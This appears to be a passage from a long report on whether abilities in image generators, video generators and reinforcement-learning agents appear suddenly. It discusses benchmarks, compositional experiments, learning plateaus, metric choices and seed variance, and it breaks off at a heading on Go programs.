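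*UltraText Bench* provides a more systematic comparison, with 432 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, for images such as menus, invoices, newspapers and comic strips. The English prompts ask for about 490 characters on average at the easiest level and about 2,390 at the hardest, spread over four to twelve places in the picture. If errors were independent, a model would need to get 99.97% of characters right for half of its pictures at the hardest level to be free of errors.

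An AI judge that can read text in pictures compares each picture with the requested text and rates it from 0 to 100. The overall score depends mostly on whether the text is correct and complete, and partly on its legibility, position and fit with the scene, so it is not a percentage of correct characters.

| Model | Overall | English, easiest | English, hardest | Chinese, easiest | Chinese, hardest |
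|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 98.6 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 97.0 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 96.5 | 97.1 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro | 90.2 | 95.7 | 80.6 | 94.5 | 92.0 |
| Boogu-Image-0.1-Base | 77.9 | 84.2 | 57.7 | 87.8 | 83.2 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 58.0 | 97.3 | 77.2 | 39.2 | 18.2 |
| Qwen-Image | 41.3 | 73.8 | 17.6 | 64.4 | 16.7 |
| GPT Image 1 | 37.9 | 75.8 | 37.9 | 30.5 | 9.1 |
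| FLUX.2 Klein, 9 billion parameters | 22.9 | 60.0 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 3.9 |
| FLUX.2 Klein, 4 billion parameters | 19.6 | 56.2 | 9.8 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7.5 | 18.5 | 9.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The two FLUX.2 Klein models are the table's closest match to Parti's comparison of sizes. More than doubling the parameters added about 3 points overall, with small gains at every level and no sign of a threshold between the two sizes. Differences between designs were larger. The 4-billion-parameter Klein outscored Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which is twice its size.

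Scale may still matter for the best results. The six highest-scoring models are available only as online services, and *UltraText Bench* does not list their sizes. The best model with published parameters, Boogu-Image-0.1-Base, was well behind on long English texts.

Older tests are becoming too easy to reveal such differences. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports that a fast version of its model scored 0.985 out of 1 on the Chinese part of LongText-Bench, but says the benchmark mostly tests texts of fewer than 100 characters. The model's developers say that, despite this score, the fast version is worse than the standard one at dense text.

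The near-perfect scores at the top of *UltraText Bench* also need some caution. *WeGenBench* (2026) warns that AI models used to read text in pictures tend to miss errors and report the expected text instead, which inflates accuracy. *UltraText Bench* includes a picture of computer code that got full marks despite malformed small characters, and another picture that got zero for accuracy although some of the requested text was visible. Ten people checked the judge's scores, but the paper does not report how often they agreed with it.

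The same system also led general rankings. According to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026), GPT Image 2 had an Elo rating of 1,339 in a blind vote run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in September, 85 points ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2. Voters choose the picture they like better, so these ratings reflect much more than spelling. Newer models had arrived by late November. kv.by's *ByteDance представила ИИ-модель Seedream 5.5 для генерации изображений* reports that ByteDance had improved the text in Seedream 5.5, and also mentions GPT-Image 2.5 and 2.6. *UltraText Bench*, which came out in October, tested none of these three models.

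Progress can look more or less sudden depending on which companies' models a person follows. Over three versions, OpenAI's scores rose from 38 to 77 to 99 on long English texts and from 9 to 18 to 99 on long Chinese texts. A customer who used only OpenAI's products would have seen Chinese writing arrive almost at once with GPT Image 2 in April 2026. One who also followed Alibaba's would probably have noticed less of a change, because Qwen-Image-2.0 had come out two months earlier and its Pro version scores 92 on the same prompts.

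## Do other abilities of image and video generators appear in steps?

Image and video generators sometimes acquire other abilities abruptly, particularly when several parts of a picture have to be right at once. Experiments on small diffusion models explain part of this, and show that a model can have an ability for some time before ordinary prompts reveal it. The evidence from large systems is harder to interpret because developers usually change the data and design along with the size.

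### Combining shapes, colours and sizes

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues trained small diffusion models to draw simple shapes. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which makes eight combinations. The models received three numbers, one for each attribute, instead of a written prompt. The training pictures showed only the large red circle and the three shapes that differ from it in one attribute. The researchers then asked the models to draw the other four combinations. The hardest was the small blue triangle, which differs in at least two attributes from everything in the training set.

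The model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes by the fourth epoch, but its pictures were mostly red until about the tenth. Around epoch 20, it began to use blue for the easier new combinations. It could not draw the small blue triangle until around epoch 40, when its score for that shape rose suddenly.

The score came from three probes, which estimated the probability that each attribute of the picture was right. The researchers multiplied the three estimates:

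score = P(shape) × P(colour) × P(size)

Suppose the probes give 0.95 for shape, 0.95 for size and 0.10 for colour. The average is 0.67, but the score, which is the product of the three, is 0.09. If colour then improves to 0.95, the average rises to 0.95 and the score to 0.86. When Okawa and colleagues plotted both measures for the small blue triangle, the average seemed to rise smoothly while the score jumped.

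Like full-string accuracy for a sign, the product reflects whether the whole picture is right. But the model learned colour last, so multiplication kept the score low while the model was learning the other two attributes. The final rise in the score mostly followed colour accuracy.

Okawa and colleagues extend the idea with a simple calculation. Suppose a task needs n skills, and at each training step the model has a probability p of acquiring each skill it still lacks. If it learns the skills independently and never loses one, the probability that it has all of them after t steps is

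P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.05, the results are:

| Training steps | One skill | All of 3 skills | All of 10 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 26% | 1% |
| 40 | 87% | 66% | 25% |
| 60 | 95% | 87% | 62% |
| 100 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Okawa and colleagues describe the curves for larger n as sharper, but the main difference is that they start rising later. With one skill, the probability climbs from 10% to 90% between about step 2 and step 45. With ten skills, it does so between about step 31 and step 89, which is a slightly longer climb. The ten-skill curve looks abrupt because it stays near zero for a long time first.

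The number of examples also mattered. Separately trained models quickly learned to change colour once the training set had about ten pictures of large blue circles. They learned to change shape only when the number of large red triangles passed a threshold.

The results were less clear in a test on photographs of celebrities, which varied by gender, smiling and hair colour. The model was again late to learn the combination furthest from its training data. However, it learned one new combination before those it had trained on, which the researchers attribute to a gender imbalance in the photographs. They also warn against applying their findings directly to large generators.

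### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

A model that fails to draw a small blue circle may be unable to draw one, or it may only be responding wrongly to the request. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found a way to tell the difference. They trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked checkpoints for small blue ones in three ways:

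- With ordinary prompts, they described the circle as in training.
- With "overprompting", they asked for a more extreme colour than they wanted.
- With "latent intervention", they changed the network's activations directly, adding or subtracting the components that represent a colour or a size.

Ordinary prompts worked nearly every time after about 8,000 training steps in some of the five runs, and failed in the others. Overprompting and latent intervention worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps onward.

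Pushing "blue" into the network did not work at earlier checkpoints, so the push alone does not explain the later success. Both methods also began to succeed at about the same point whatever the random seed. In a further test, the researchers took the module that processes the prompt from the end of a successful run and put it into earlier checkpoints. With this module, ordinary prompts also began to work at about 6,000 steps. The rest of the network could already draw small blue circles by then, and later training mainly taught the model to connect the request with that ability.

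The delay can be much longer. On the celebrity photographs, latent intervention began to produce women in hats at around 500,000 training steps, but ordinary prompts still had not done so after 2 million. A developer who tested only with ordinary prompts would have missed the ability, and a better way of prompting could later have made it seem to appear suddenly, with no change to the model. Park and colleagues suggest that large generators also have such hidden abilities, though most of their evidence comes from simple shapes.

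*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) reports a similar result for a general image generator given extra training by reinforcement learning. It compared 32 pictures per prompt from before and after this training. Between 97% and 98% of the improvement came on prompts the original model had already got right at least once, so the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

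In a new training run restricted to 60 of the 80 kinds of object in the test, reliability improved first, even for the objects left out, and successes on previously unsolved prompts came later. For 13 of those prompts, the original model had a success rate of at most 5.5% over 128 attempts each. After 78,000 images of training, the average was 45%. A test with only a few attempts per prompt could miss the original model's rare successes and so make the ability look new.

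### Harder editing in BAGEL

In *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tracked several abilities through the training of BAGEL, a ByteDance model that both interprets and generates images. It has 14 billion parameters and uses 7 billion at a time. The two main stages of training covered about 5.1 trillion tokens. For each ability, the researchers recorded how many tokens BAGEL needed to reach 85% of its peak score on that ability.

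| Ability | Test | Tokens needed | Share of the two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding images | Average of six benchmarks | 0.18 trillion | 4% |
| Generating images | GenEval | 0.68 trillion | 13% |
| Ordinary editing | GEdit-Bench | 2.64 trillion | 52% |
| Harder editing | IntelligentBench | 3.61 trillion | 71% |

GenEval checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. GEdit-Bench uses real editing requests. IntelligentBench has 350 editing tasks that require knowledge or reasoning, such as showing a closed cabinet with its drawers open. OpenAI's GPT-4o grades each result from 0 to 2, and the researchers convert the total to a score out of 100.

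The order arose partly because BAGEL's developers built it from a language model and an image encoder that others had already trained, which gave it a long head start in understanding images.

The table also doesn't show how abrupt each rise was. A score that climbed in a straight line from zero would reach 85% of its final value at 4.3 trillion tokens, later than any point in the table. The case for a jump in harder editing depends on its curve, which stayed low until about 3 trillion tokens and then tripled from 15 to 45. The score seems to have reached about 38, or 85% of its final value, within 0.6 trillion tokens of the start of this rise, which is 12% of training. Until 3.5 trillion tokens, BAGEL tended to return the original picture almost unchanged.

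Deng and colleagues changed the training at around the time the score began to rise. (The change came at 2.5 trillion tokens according to their schedule, but at 3 trillion according to their discussion.) They raised the resolution of the images and increased the share of examples that interleave text with images or video from 25% to 45%. Some of these examples were edits. Deng and colleagues point out that the higher resolution had little effect on ordinary editing. The new mixture of data could still have caused the jump in harder editing, and only a second run with the old mixture could show whether the jump would have happened anyway.

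Harder editing appears to combine several abilities, as in the experiments with shapes. When the researchers removed the image encoder's tokens, which carry information about a picture's content, the score for harder editing fell by 16%, while the score for ordinary editing barely changed. The finished BAGEL model scored 55.3 on IntelligentBench when it wrote out its reasoning before editing, up from 44.9 when it didn't. That gain is about a third as large as the jump during training.

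### From Veo 2 to Veo 3

Google's video generator Veo 3 can do many things that its developers did not specifically train it to do. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind gave it a starting picture and a written instruction, such as to move a red circle through a maze, and checked whether the resulting video followed the instruction. They tried 62 tasks twelve times each. They also measured its performance on seven tasks that were either new or more exact versions of those 62, and compared it with that of Veo 2, which Google had announced about five months before Veo 3.

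Veo 3 solved 78% of mazes on a 5-by-5 grid at least once in ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2. If all the mazes were equally hard, the success rate per attempt would be about 14% for Veo 3 and 1.5% for Veo 2. As with Parti's 16 pictures per prompt, the extra attempts widen the gap between the models, here from about 13 percentage points to 64.

In another test, the models had to line up all the animals in a picture, which contained between one and nine. Veo 3 produced the right number within ten attempts in up to 93% of cases, while Veo 2 performed at about the level of chance. But random guessing among nine possible answers would succeed at least once in ten attempts 69% of the time, so the improvement is smaller than the 93% figure suggests.

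Veo 3's gains over Veo 2 were uneven. In visual analogies, Veo 3 could apply a change of colour or size from one pair of objects to another, which Veo 2 struggled to do. Both models did worse than chance when the change was a reflection or a rotation. Veo 3 usually reflected or rotated the object, but about the wrong axis.

The success rate also depended on what the researchers counted as success. When asked to show a person retrieving a walnut from an aquarium, Veo 3 showed the person using a tool in 92% of videos, but the tool avoided passing through the glass in only 8%. Success rates varied with the wording of the prompt too, from 4% to 68% across ten ways of asking Veo 3 to complete a symmetrical pattern of random colours.

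None of this isolates the effect of scale. Wiedemer and colleagues do not give the models' sizes, training data or computation. Veo 3 may be larger, but it may also have trained on more useful videos or had better fine-tuning. Google's service also uses a language model to rewrite prompts, which the researchers think probably solved some tasks, such as Sudoku, though they found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone. Even if the two models differed only in size, they would give only two points on a curve.

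The comparison doesn't show a jump in calendar time either. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved small mazes more often than Veo 3 when Gemini was given them as text, and specialised programs were still better than Veo 3 at tasks such as finding the edges of objects.

Some later papers use "emergence" for changes that happen while a trained model is generating a video. *Thinking in Frames* (2026) found that video models could solve longer problems than those in their training when they generated more frames. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) examined the denoising process, in which a model may begin with several possible routes and gradually remove all but one. The network's parameters stay the same during generation, so these changes are not caused by differences in training time or scale.

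### Controlled tests of size and data

Broad measures of image quality improve smoothly with scale. *Abra* (2026) trained text-to-image models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters and found that FID and a measure of how well images match their captions followed predictable trends as computation grew. As with Parti, these trends do not rule out jumps in particular abilities.

More training data also brought gradual gains in *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), which trained the video generator Wan2.2 on up to a million clips of puzzles and other reasoning tasks. Performance rose on both the kinds of task in the training set and new ones, then levelled off well below human performance. The scoring gives partial credit, which may have made some jumps look gradual. In one task, a model has to guide a dot through a maze to a key and then to a matching door, but it can earn 30% of the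 points just for moving the dot properly.

*VGI-Bench* (2026) compared video models trained on this collection with their original versions on more realistic tasks. The trained models did better on some tasks unlike the training material, but no better on some that resembled it. The smooth average therefore combines quite different results for individual abilities.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, tested one ability in models of seven sizes, from 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model received a picture of a solved 2×2×2 Rubik's cube and a list of nine turns, and had to generate a video of the turns. The camera showed only three faces, so the model had to keep track of stickers that went out of view and came back. A simulator provided the correct colours for every frame.

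The models learned to draw a convincing cube long before they got the colours right. In one example from a model with 270 million parameters, the cube had the right geometry after 0.034 petaflop/s-days of computation. The colours of all 12 visible stickers were first correct after 0.57 petaflop/s-days, about 17 times as much.

The effect of model size depended on the amount of training. With about 0.1 petaflop/s-days of training compute, a model with 70 million parameters got every visible sticker correct after 44.6% of turns, compared with 0.3% for a model with 1 billion. The larger model reached 83.7% at 3.14 petaflop/s-days. Someone who compared the two only at the lower amount of compute would conclude that increasing model size removed the ability.

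The training loss did not reflect this difference. After 1.5 million videos, the 1-billion-parameter model had a lower loss than the 70-million-parameter model, but it got every sticker correct after only 3.7% of turns, compared with 41% for the smaller model.

Network design could matter as much as size. Guo and colleagues trained three networks of about 95 million parameters on the same million videos.

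| Network | Individual stickers correct | All 12 visible stickers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 22 narrow layers | 25% | 4% |
| 14 medium layers | 52% | 24% |
| 10 wide layers | 78% | 37% |

These results also test the idea that the chance of getting a whole task right is the product of the chances of getting each part right. The 10-layer network got 78% of stickers right, so if its errors were independent, it would get all 12 right only 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). It actually did so 37% of the time, which means that errors tended to occur together, probably because one wrong turn misplaces several stickers.

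The models that generated the whole video at once, instead of one part after another, never acquired the full ability. At every checkpoint, they got at least one of the nine turns wrong in every test video.

The puzzle itself was not very hard. When networks with only 2.8 million parameters worked with lists of sticker colours instead of video, they got all the visible stickers right after 20 turns in 94% to 99.9% of tests. Information about the stickers also helped the video models, much as access to letters helped image generators spell. When Guo and colleagues also trained a 20-million-parameter video model to predict the colours explicitly, and fed its predictions back into video generation, the share of turns with every visible sticker correct rose from 31% to 67% with the same number of videos.

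## Why does gradual training produce sudden abilities?

An ability can appear suddenly because of how a system learns, how its task is structured, or how researchers score the results. More than one of these may apply to the same case, but experiments can separate them by changing one and keeping the others fixed. If the learning process causes the jump, a different learning method should make the ability appear sooner on the same task. If the task causes it, the ability should appear sooner when researchers reward each step separately or let the agent practise close to the goal. If the scoring causes it, the jump should disappear when researchers give partial credit to the outputs they already have.

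### A choice between two actions

The effect of learning is easiest to see in an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which earns a reward of 1 and the other nothing. Its policy has a single adjustable number, θ, and picks the rewarded action with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θ))

Since only that action pays, p is also the agent's average reward. Policy-gradient methods, which include the one that trained the hide-and-seek agents, change θ in proportion to its effect on the average reward. For this curve the effect is p(1 − p), so

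dθ/dt = p(1 − p)

Each small change in θ then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

Integrating this formula gives the time the agent needs to get from one probability to another:

time from p₀ to p₁ = F(p₁) − F(p₀), where F(p) = 2 ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) − 1 ÷ p + 1 ÷ (1 − p)

An agent that starts at p = 0.01 takes about 95 time units to reach 0.1, only about 27 more to reach 0.9, and then another 95 to reach 0.99. The units are arbitrary because they depend on the size of each adjustment. The agent's reward plateaus, climbs steeply and plateaus again, although the same smooth formula applies throughout.

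The first plateau exists because the agent rarely tries the action it needs to learn. At p = 0.01, a rewarded attempt changes θ a lot, but 99 attempts in 100 earn no reward. If a teacher instead shows the agent the right action every time, the formula becomes dp/dt = p(1 − p)², and p takes 2.5 units of time to reach 0.1 and 13 more to reach 0.9. The time spent below 0.1 falls from 78% of the total to 16%.

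Real agents have to estimate the effect of θ from a limited number of attempts. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that this kind of learning still finds the best action eventually, but it has the same plateaus and can be very slow from a bad start. The paper's guarantee depends on the square of the best action's lowest probability during training, so a tenfold drop in that probability makes the guarantee about a hundred times weaker.

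*An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) compared learning methods on the same task, with the same score. Its agents chose among three actions, only one of which gave a positive average reward. When the agents began equally likely to choose each action, every method did well. When they began with a strong preference for a poor action, agents using the standard methods learned nothing, while those using the alternative learned to choose the good one. Only the learning method differed between these agents, so the failure came from the method.

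The formula fits AlphaZero less well because its network learns to imitate the moves its search prefers, so it can learn a move without first playing it and being rewarded. But the search favours moves the network already rates as probable, so it may still rarely explore a good move the network underrates.

### Ray interference

Plateaus can get much longer when an agent has several skills to learn. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied an agent that faces two situations, with a different right action in each. The policy has one adjustable number for each situation and a third that favours the same action in both. If J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations, then

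dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

and J₂ follows the same formula with the two swapped. The first term is the two-action formula again, doubled because two adjustable numbers now help. The second term is the interference, which arises because improving one skill pushes the shared number in the wrong direction for the other.

Suppose J₁ is 0.2 and J₂ is 0.05. Then J₁ rises by 0.044 per time unit while J₂ falls by 0.003. The agent gets rewards mostly in the first situation, so it learns mostly about that one and loses some of the little skill it had in the second. The interference fades once the agent has nearly mastered the first situation. But by then J₂ may be lower than when training began, and the agent goes through a long plateau before it improves in the second situation.

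Schaul and colleagues calculate that, if both skills start near zero, one skill at first suppresses the other from more than half of the possible starting points. When they expanded the problem to eight situations and eight actions, the agent typically learned about three skills and then hit a plateau. It learned most of the others one at a time, and each plateau lasted far longer than the one before.

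These plateaus occur only when an agent uses a shared network and learns from its own choices. Schaul and colleagues found that ray interference disappeared when they gave each situation its own parameters, and also when the agent learned from random actions or from a teacher. They suggest the same controls for larger systems, either training a separate network for each skill or using data that doesn't depend on how well the agent plays.

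It is unclear how often ray interference causes plateaus outside this small model. Schaul and colleagues suspect it does in some Atari games, but they point out that many complex agents learn without visible plateaus. Learning one skill can also help agents learn another, as fort building helped the hiders learn to lock ramps.

### Settling for a simple strategy

An agent can also spend a long time using a simple strategy that works fairly well. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner, but in other games it could be anywhere. In one run, the mouse first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left region and passed through the cheese if it could on the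 way. It went straight to the cheese only in the last stage.

The mouse's policy changed little during each stage and rapidly between stages. Regret is the gap between the mouse's expected reward and the best possible one, and the grid was small enough for the researchers to calculate it exactly. The sharp falls in regret therefore did not come from a noisy test, nor did they come from all-or-nothing scoring, because the reward also depended on how quickly the mouse arrived.

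Elliott and colleagues explain the stages with a theory of an idealised learner that balances regret against complexity. With little data, the learner favours a simple strategy. It switches to a more complex and better one when the number of games, n, satisfies

n ÷ ln n = extra complexity ÷ reduction in regret

If the better strategy has an extra complexity of 10 and reduces regret by 0.1, the learner switches to it after about 650 games. If it reduces regret by only 0.05, the learner switches after about 1,460 games. In the experiments, the researchers' estimate of complexity rose sharply at the transitions, as the theory predicts, but they have not proved that ordinary training behaves like the idealised learner.

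Not every run went through all the stages, and the stages also depended on the task. When the cheese was equally likely to be anywhere, the mouse had no reason to learn the strategies that favour the corner.

### Tasks that need several steps

A task that rewards only a complete sequence of actions can hide an agent's progress. Suppose an agent must get five steps right and has the same independent chance of success at each.

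| Chance of each step | Chance of all five | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 100,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.24% | About 410 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 32 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 1.7 |

Suppose an agent is rewarded only if it takes five correct steps in a row, and it has a 10% chance of taking each one. It gets its first reward after about 100,000 attempts on average, so at first it has almost nothing to learn from. If it becomes three times as likely to take each step, it succeeds 243 times as often. This calculation doesn't explain how the agent improves at the steps while rewards are so rare. It may improve by chance, through another task that uses the same steps, or on easier versions of the same task.

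*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) mathematically analyses the role of easier versions of a task. It considers a small Transformer that has to apply a list of operations in the right order and earns a reward only if the final result is correct. The network can already carry out each operation, but must learn which one comes next. For lists above a certain length, the learning signal at the start of training shrinks exponentially as the list gets longer. A network that receives the correct answer at every step can still learn, but that comparison changes both the feedback and the learning method, so it doesn't separate their effects.

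Their analysis of mixed training is a cleaner test of the task, because only the mix of list lengths differs. If the lengths increase moderately, such as from 4 to 8, 16 and 32 steps, skill on one length soon helps with the next. If the mixture goes straight from 4 steps to 32, the network masters the short lists, but its success rate on the long ones stays near zero for a long time. Once that rate reaches 1%, it climbs to 99% comparatively quickly. During the plateau, practice on the short lists continues to improve the network internally, even though its scores hardly change.

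The theorems apply only to this simplified network, but Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. A smooth range of lengths produced steady progress, while wide gaps between lengths led to long plateaus, some of which ended in jumps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also finds that practice on single steps can suddenly make longer tasks solvable. The paper adds that this training can weaken less common skills, because the training maximises the average reward.

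Starting hide-and-seek agents in useful positions, as Chen and colleagues did, and weakening Roshan in Dota 2 also let agents earn rewards before they could do the whole task.

A task may also need a network of a minimum size, however long the training lasts. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a Transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty without enough layers. This would produce a real threshold as networks grow. But a test that mixed many difficulties might still show gradual progress, because each added layer could let the network solve a few more of the problems.

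### Creating emergence by choosing a measure

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of the jumps reported in language models result from how the models are scored. To show that scoring alone can create a jump, they chose metrics that made image networks seem to gain abilities suddenly. They used vision because they knew of no abrupt jumps in that field, although Parti's developers had published their sign images the year before.

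One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then try to reconstruct it. As the networks got larger, their average reconstruction error fell smoothly. But when the researchers measured only the share of pictures with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct pictures seemed to appear suddenly as the networks grew. Suppose four networks of increasing size make errors of 0.0060, 0.0050, 0.0041 and 0.0033 on every picture. With a cutoff of 0.0040, the first three score 0% and the last scores 100%.

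In the other experiments, Transformers classified handwritten characters from many alphabets, and an older type of network classified handwritten digits. Accuracy on single images rose gradually with network size. When the researchers gave credit only if a network classified every image in a small set correctly, the rise looked abrupt, especially if they tested few sizes. The calculation is the same as for a sign with several letters.

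The researchers also reversed the process with GPT-3. On four-digit addition, accuracy seemed to jump as models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. When the researchers generated more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. Their correct answers were so rare that the original test had too few questions to detect them.

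To find out how common the effect was, Schaeffer and colleagues screened results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, using an emergence score. This score divides the difference between the highest and lowest results by the typical difference between neighbouring models. At most 5 of the 39 preferred measures showed possible emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, questions this criterion. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would plainly show a jump at the last step, but their emergence score would be only 8.5, far below the threshold of 100 that the survey gives.

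In their other check, which did not rely on this score, Schaeffer and colleagues used a list of emergent abilities that another researcher had compiled by hand. More than 92% of the cases used one of two measures, neither of which gives partial credit. This is good evidence that scoring contributes to many reported jumps, but settling any one case requires rescoring the outputs. The researchers say explicitly that language models may have some emergent abilities.

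### When the threshold matters

People often care about the threshold itself. A shopkeeper cannot use a sign that says "Welcme Friends!", and a seeker that gets most of the way up a ramp still can't see over the wall. Replacing the all-or-nothing score with a smooth one doesn't make the sign usable any earlier. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) raises the related objection that the choice of measure depends on what counts as mastering the task as well as on the mathematics.

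Schaeffer and colleagues partly accept this. They write that the best measure may depend on human preferences, and that they know of no studies of whether people's judgements have such thresholds. Their argument is therefore stronger as advice about forecasting than as a claim that nothing important changes suddenly. A developer who counts wrong letters can predict that usable signs are coming, but customers may still start buying them suddenly.

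The forecast works only if a suitable partial score exists and someone has thought of it. For spelling, counting correct letters is an obvious choice. OpenAI had not foreseen box surfing, so it had no reason to devise such a score for it.

### Variation between seeds

Two runs with the same settings can have different random seeds, which determine the network's initial parameters and the order of its training data. The three runs of the two-action agent below start with slightly different probabilities and show how much a small initial difference can matter.

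| Starting probability | Time to reach 0.1 | Time to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 43 | 70 |
| 0.01 | 95 | 121 |
| 0.005 | 196 | 223 |

Each run climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 in 27 time units, but the average of the three runs takes about 160. Averaging therefore hides the jumps here, as it can in hide-and-seek. Schaul and colleagues warn that averaging also tends to hide plateaus, and they recommend looking at single runs.

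Averages can also suggest patterns that individual runs lack. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of plots, often averaged over about a dozen runs, in which a language model stops improving as its answers become less varied. The paper argues that a strong connection between the two trends should also be visible within each run.

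Seeds can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models get larger, because researchers usually train only one network of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small Transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of networks that did well and one of networks that failed. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the average rose more smoothly because the share of successful networks grew gradually.

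Suppose a successful network scores 90 and a failed one scores 5, and that 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of networks succeed at four increasing sizes. The average scores are about 14, 31, 56 and 82. If a researcher trains one network of each size, the most likely scores are 5, 5, 90 and 90, and the researcher may conclude that the third size is the threshold. Another researcher using different seeds may place the threshold elsewhere. In a counting task with 250 networks per size, Zhao and colleagues found one seed whose scores jumped with size and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line.

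The two clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not produce them. These results count against the view that a smoother score always removes a jump, and against treating the size at which one network succeeds as the minimum. On the addition task, the first successes appeared abruptly at three layers, or at a width of two attention heads (parallel units within a layer), well below the sizes at which most networks succeeded. Networks with a single layer failed at every width tested.

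Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters in a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They made 80 copies of the model, reset the last attention layer and output layer of each with a different seed, and continued training them on news articles and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the training material, some copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. All the copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored about 25% or higher. The clusters may look different in large models trained from scratch, which the researchers did not test because training 80 of them would cost too much.

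### Logarithmic axes

A jump can look steeper or gentler depending on whether the time axis is linear or logarithmic. On a logarithmic axis, the width of a rise from time t₁ to time t₂ is proportional to log(t₂ ÷ t₁), so early changes take up more room and late ones less. If a plot of the two-action agent runs from 1 to 220 time units, the late climb from 0.1 to 0.9 takes up 12% of the width on a linear axis and 5% on a logarithmic one, so it looks more abrupt on the logarithmic axis. AlphaZero's early rise in probe scores looked more gradual on a logarithmic axis.

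Logarithmic axes can also make plateaus look equally long when they are not. A plateau from 100 to 200 steps looks as wide as one from 1,000 to 2,000, although the second lasts ten times as long. Plots of ability against model size nearly always use a logarithmic axis for size, because the sizes differ so much.

A logarithmic vertical axis makes small success rates visible. The five-step task's rates of 0.001%, 0.24%, 3.1% and 59% look like a sudden rise at the end on an ordinary scale, but on a logarithmic scale the first increase is the largest. But researchers need enough attempts to measure the small rates. If the true rate were 0.001%, a test of 1,000 attempts would have no successes 99% of the time.

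### Likely causes in each case

The likely causes of most jumps in game agents and image generators are inferred from how the systems work. Few researchers have tested whether a jump disappears when they change only the learning method, only the task or only the score.

| Case | Likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers learn to use ramps | Task: the full sequence of moves rarely happens by chance | Partly tested: better starting positions halved the experience needed to reach ramp defence in a simpler game |
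| Hiders learn to lock ramps | Task: the autocurriculum made locking ramps useful, and hiders already had most of the skill | Untested |
| Seekers learn to surf on boxes | Task: the full sequence of moves rarely happens by chance | Untested |
| AlphaZero adopts standard openings | Task: good openings depend on knowing what the pieces are worth | Untested |
| The mouse changes its strategy | Learning: a simple strategy works well enough for a long time | Partly tested: complexity rose at the transitions, as predicted |
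| Deeper networks do better in mazes | Task: getting closer to a wall does not get the agent past it, and the route may need a minimum depth | Partly tested: depth improved both exploration and learning, but a minimum depth is untested |
| A small model learns to draw a small blue triangle | Measure: the score multiplies three attributes, and the model learned colour last | Tested: the average of the three rose smoothly |
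| Parti writes short signs correctly | Measure and task: one wrong letter spoils a sign, and tokens hide the spelling | Untested in Parti; access to letters improved spelling in other generators |
| BAGEL learns harder editing | Task: the edits need several abilities at once, or the new training data taught them | Untested: nobody has reported a run with the old data |

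## Did game-playing strength jump from year to year?

Strength jumped in computer Go. Between October 2015 and October 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo programs improved as much as earlier programs would have in about 14 years at their usual rate. Chess programs improved at a fairly even pace for decades, and AlphaZero does not seem to have been far ahead of them. In 2026, general AI models' scores on a test of unfamiliar games rose from almost nothing to over 60% within about six months, but the test was too new to have an earlier trend for comparison.

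### Go programs before AlphaGo

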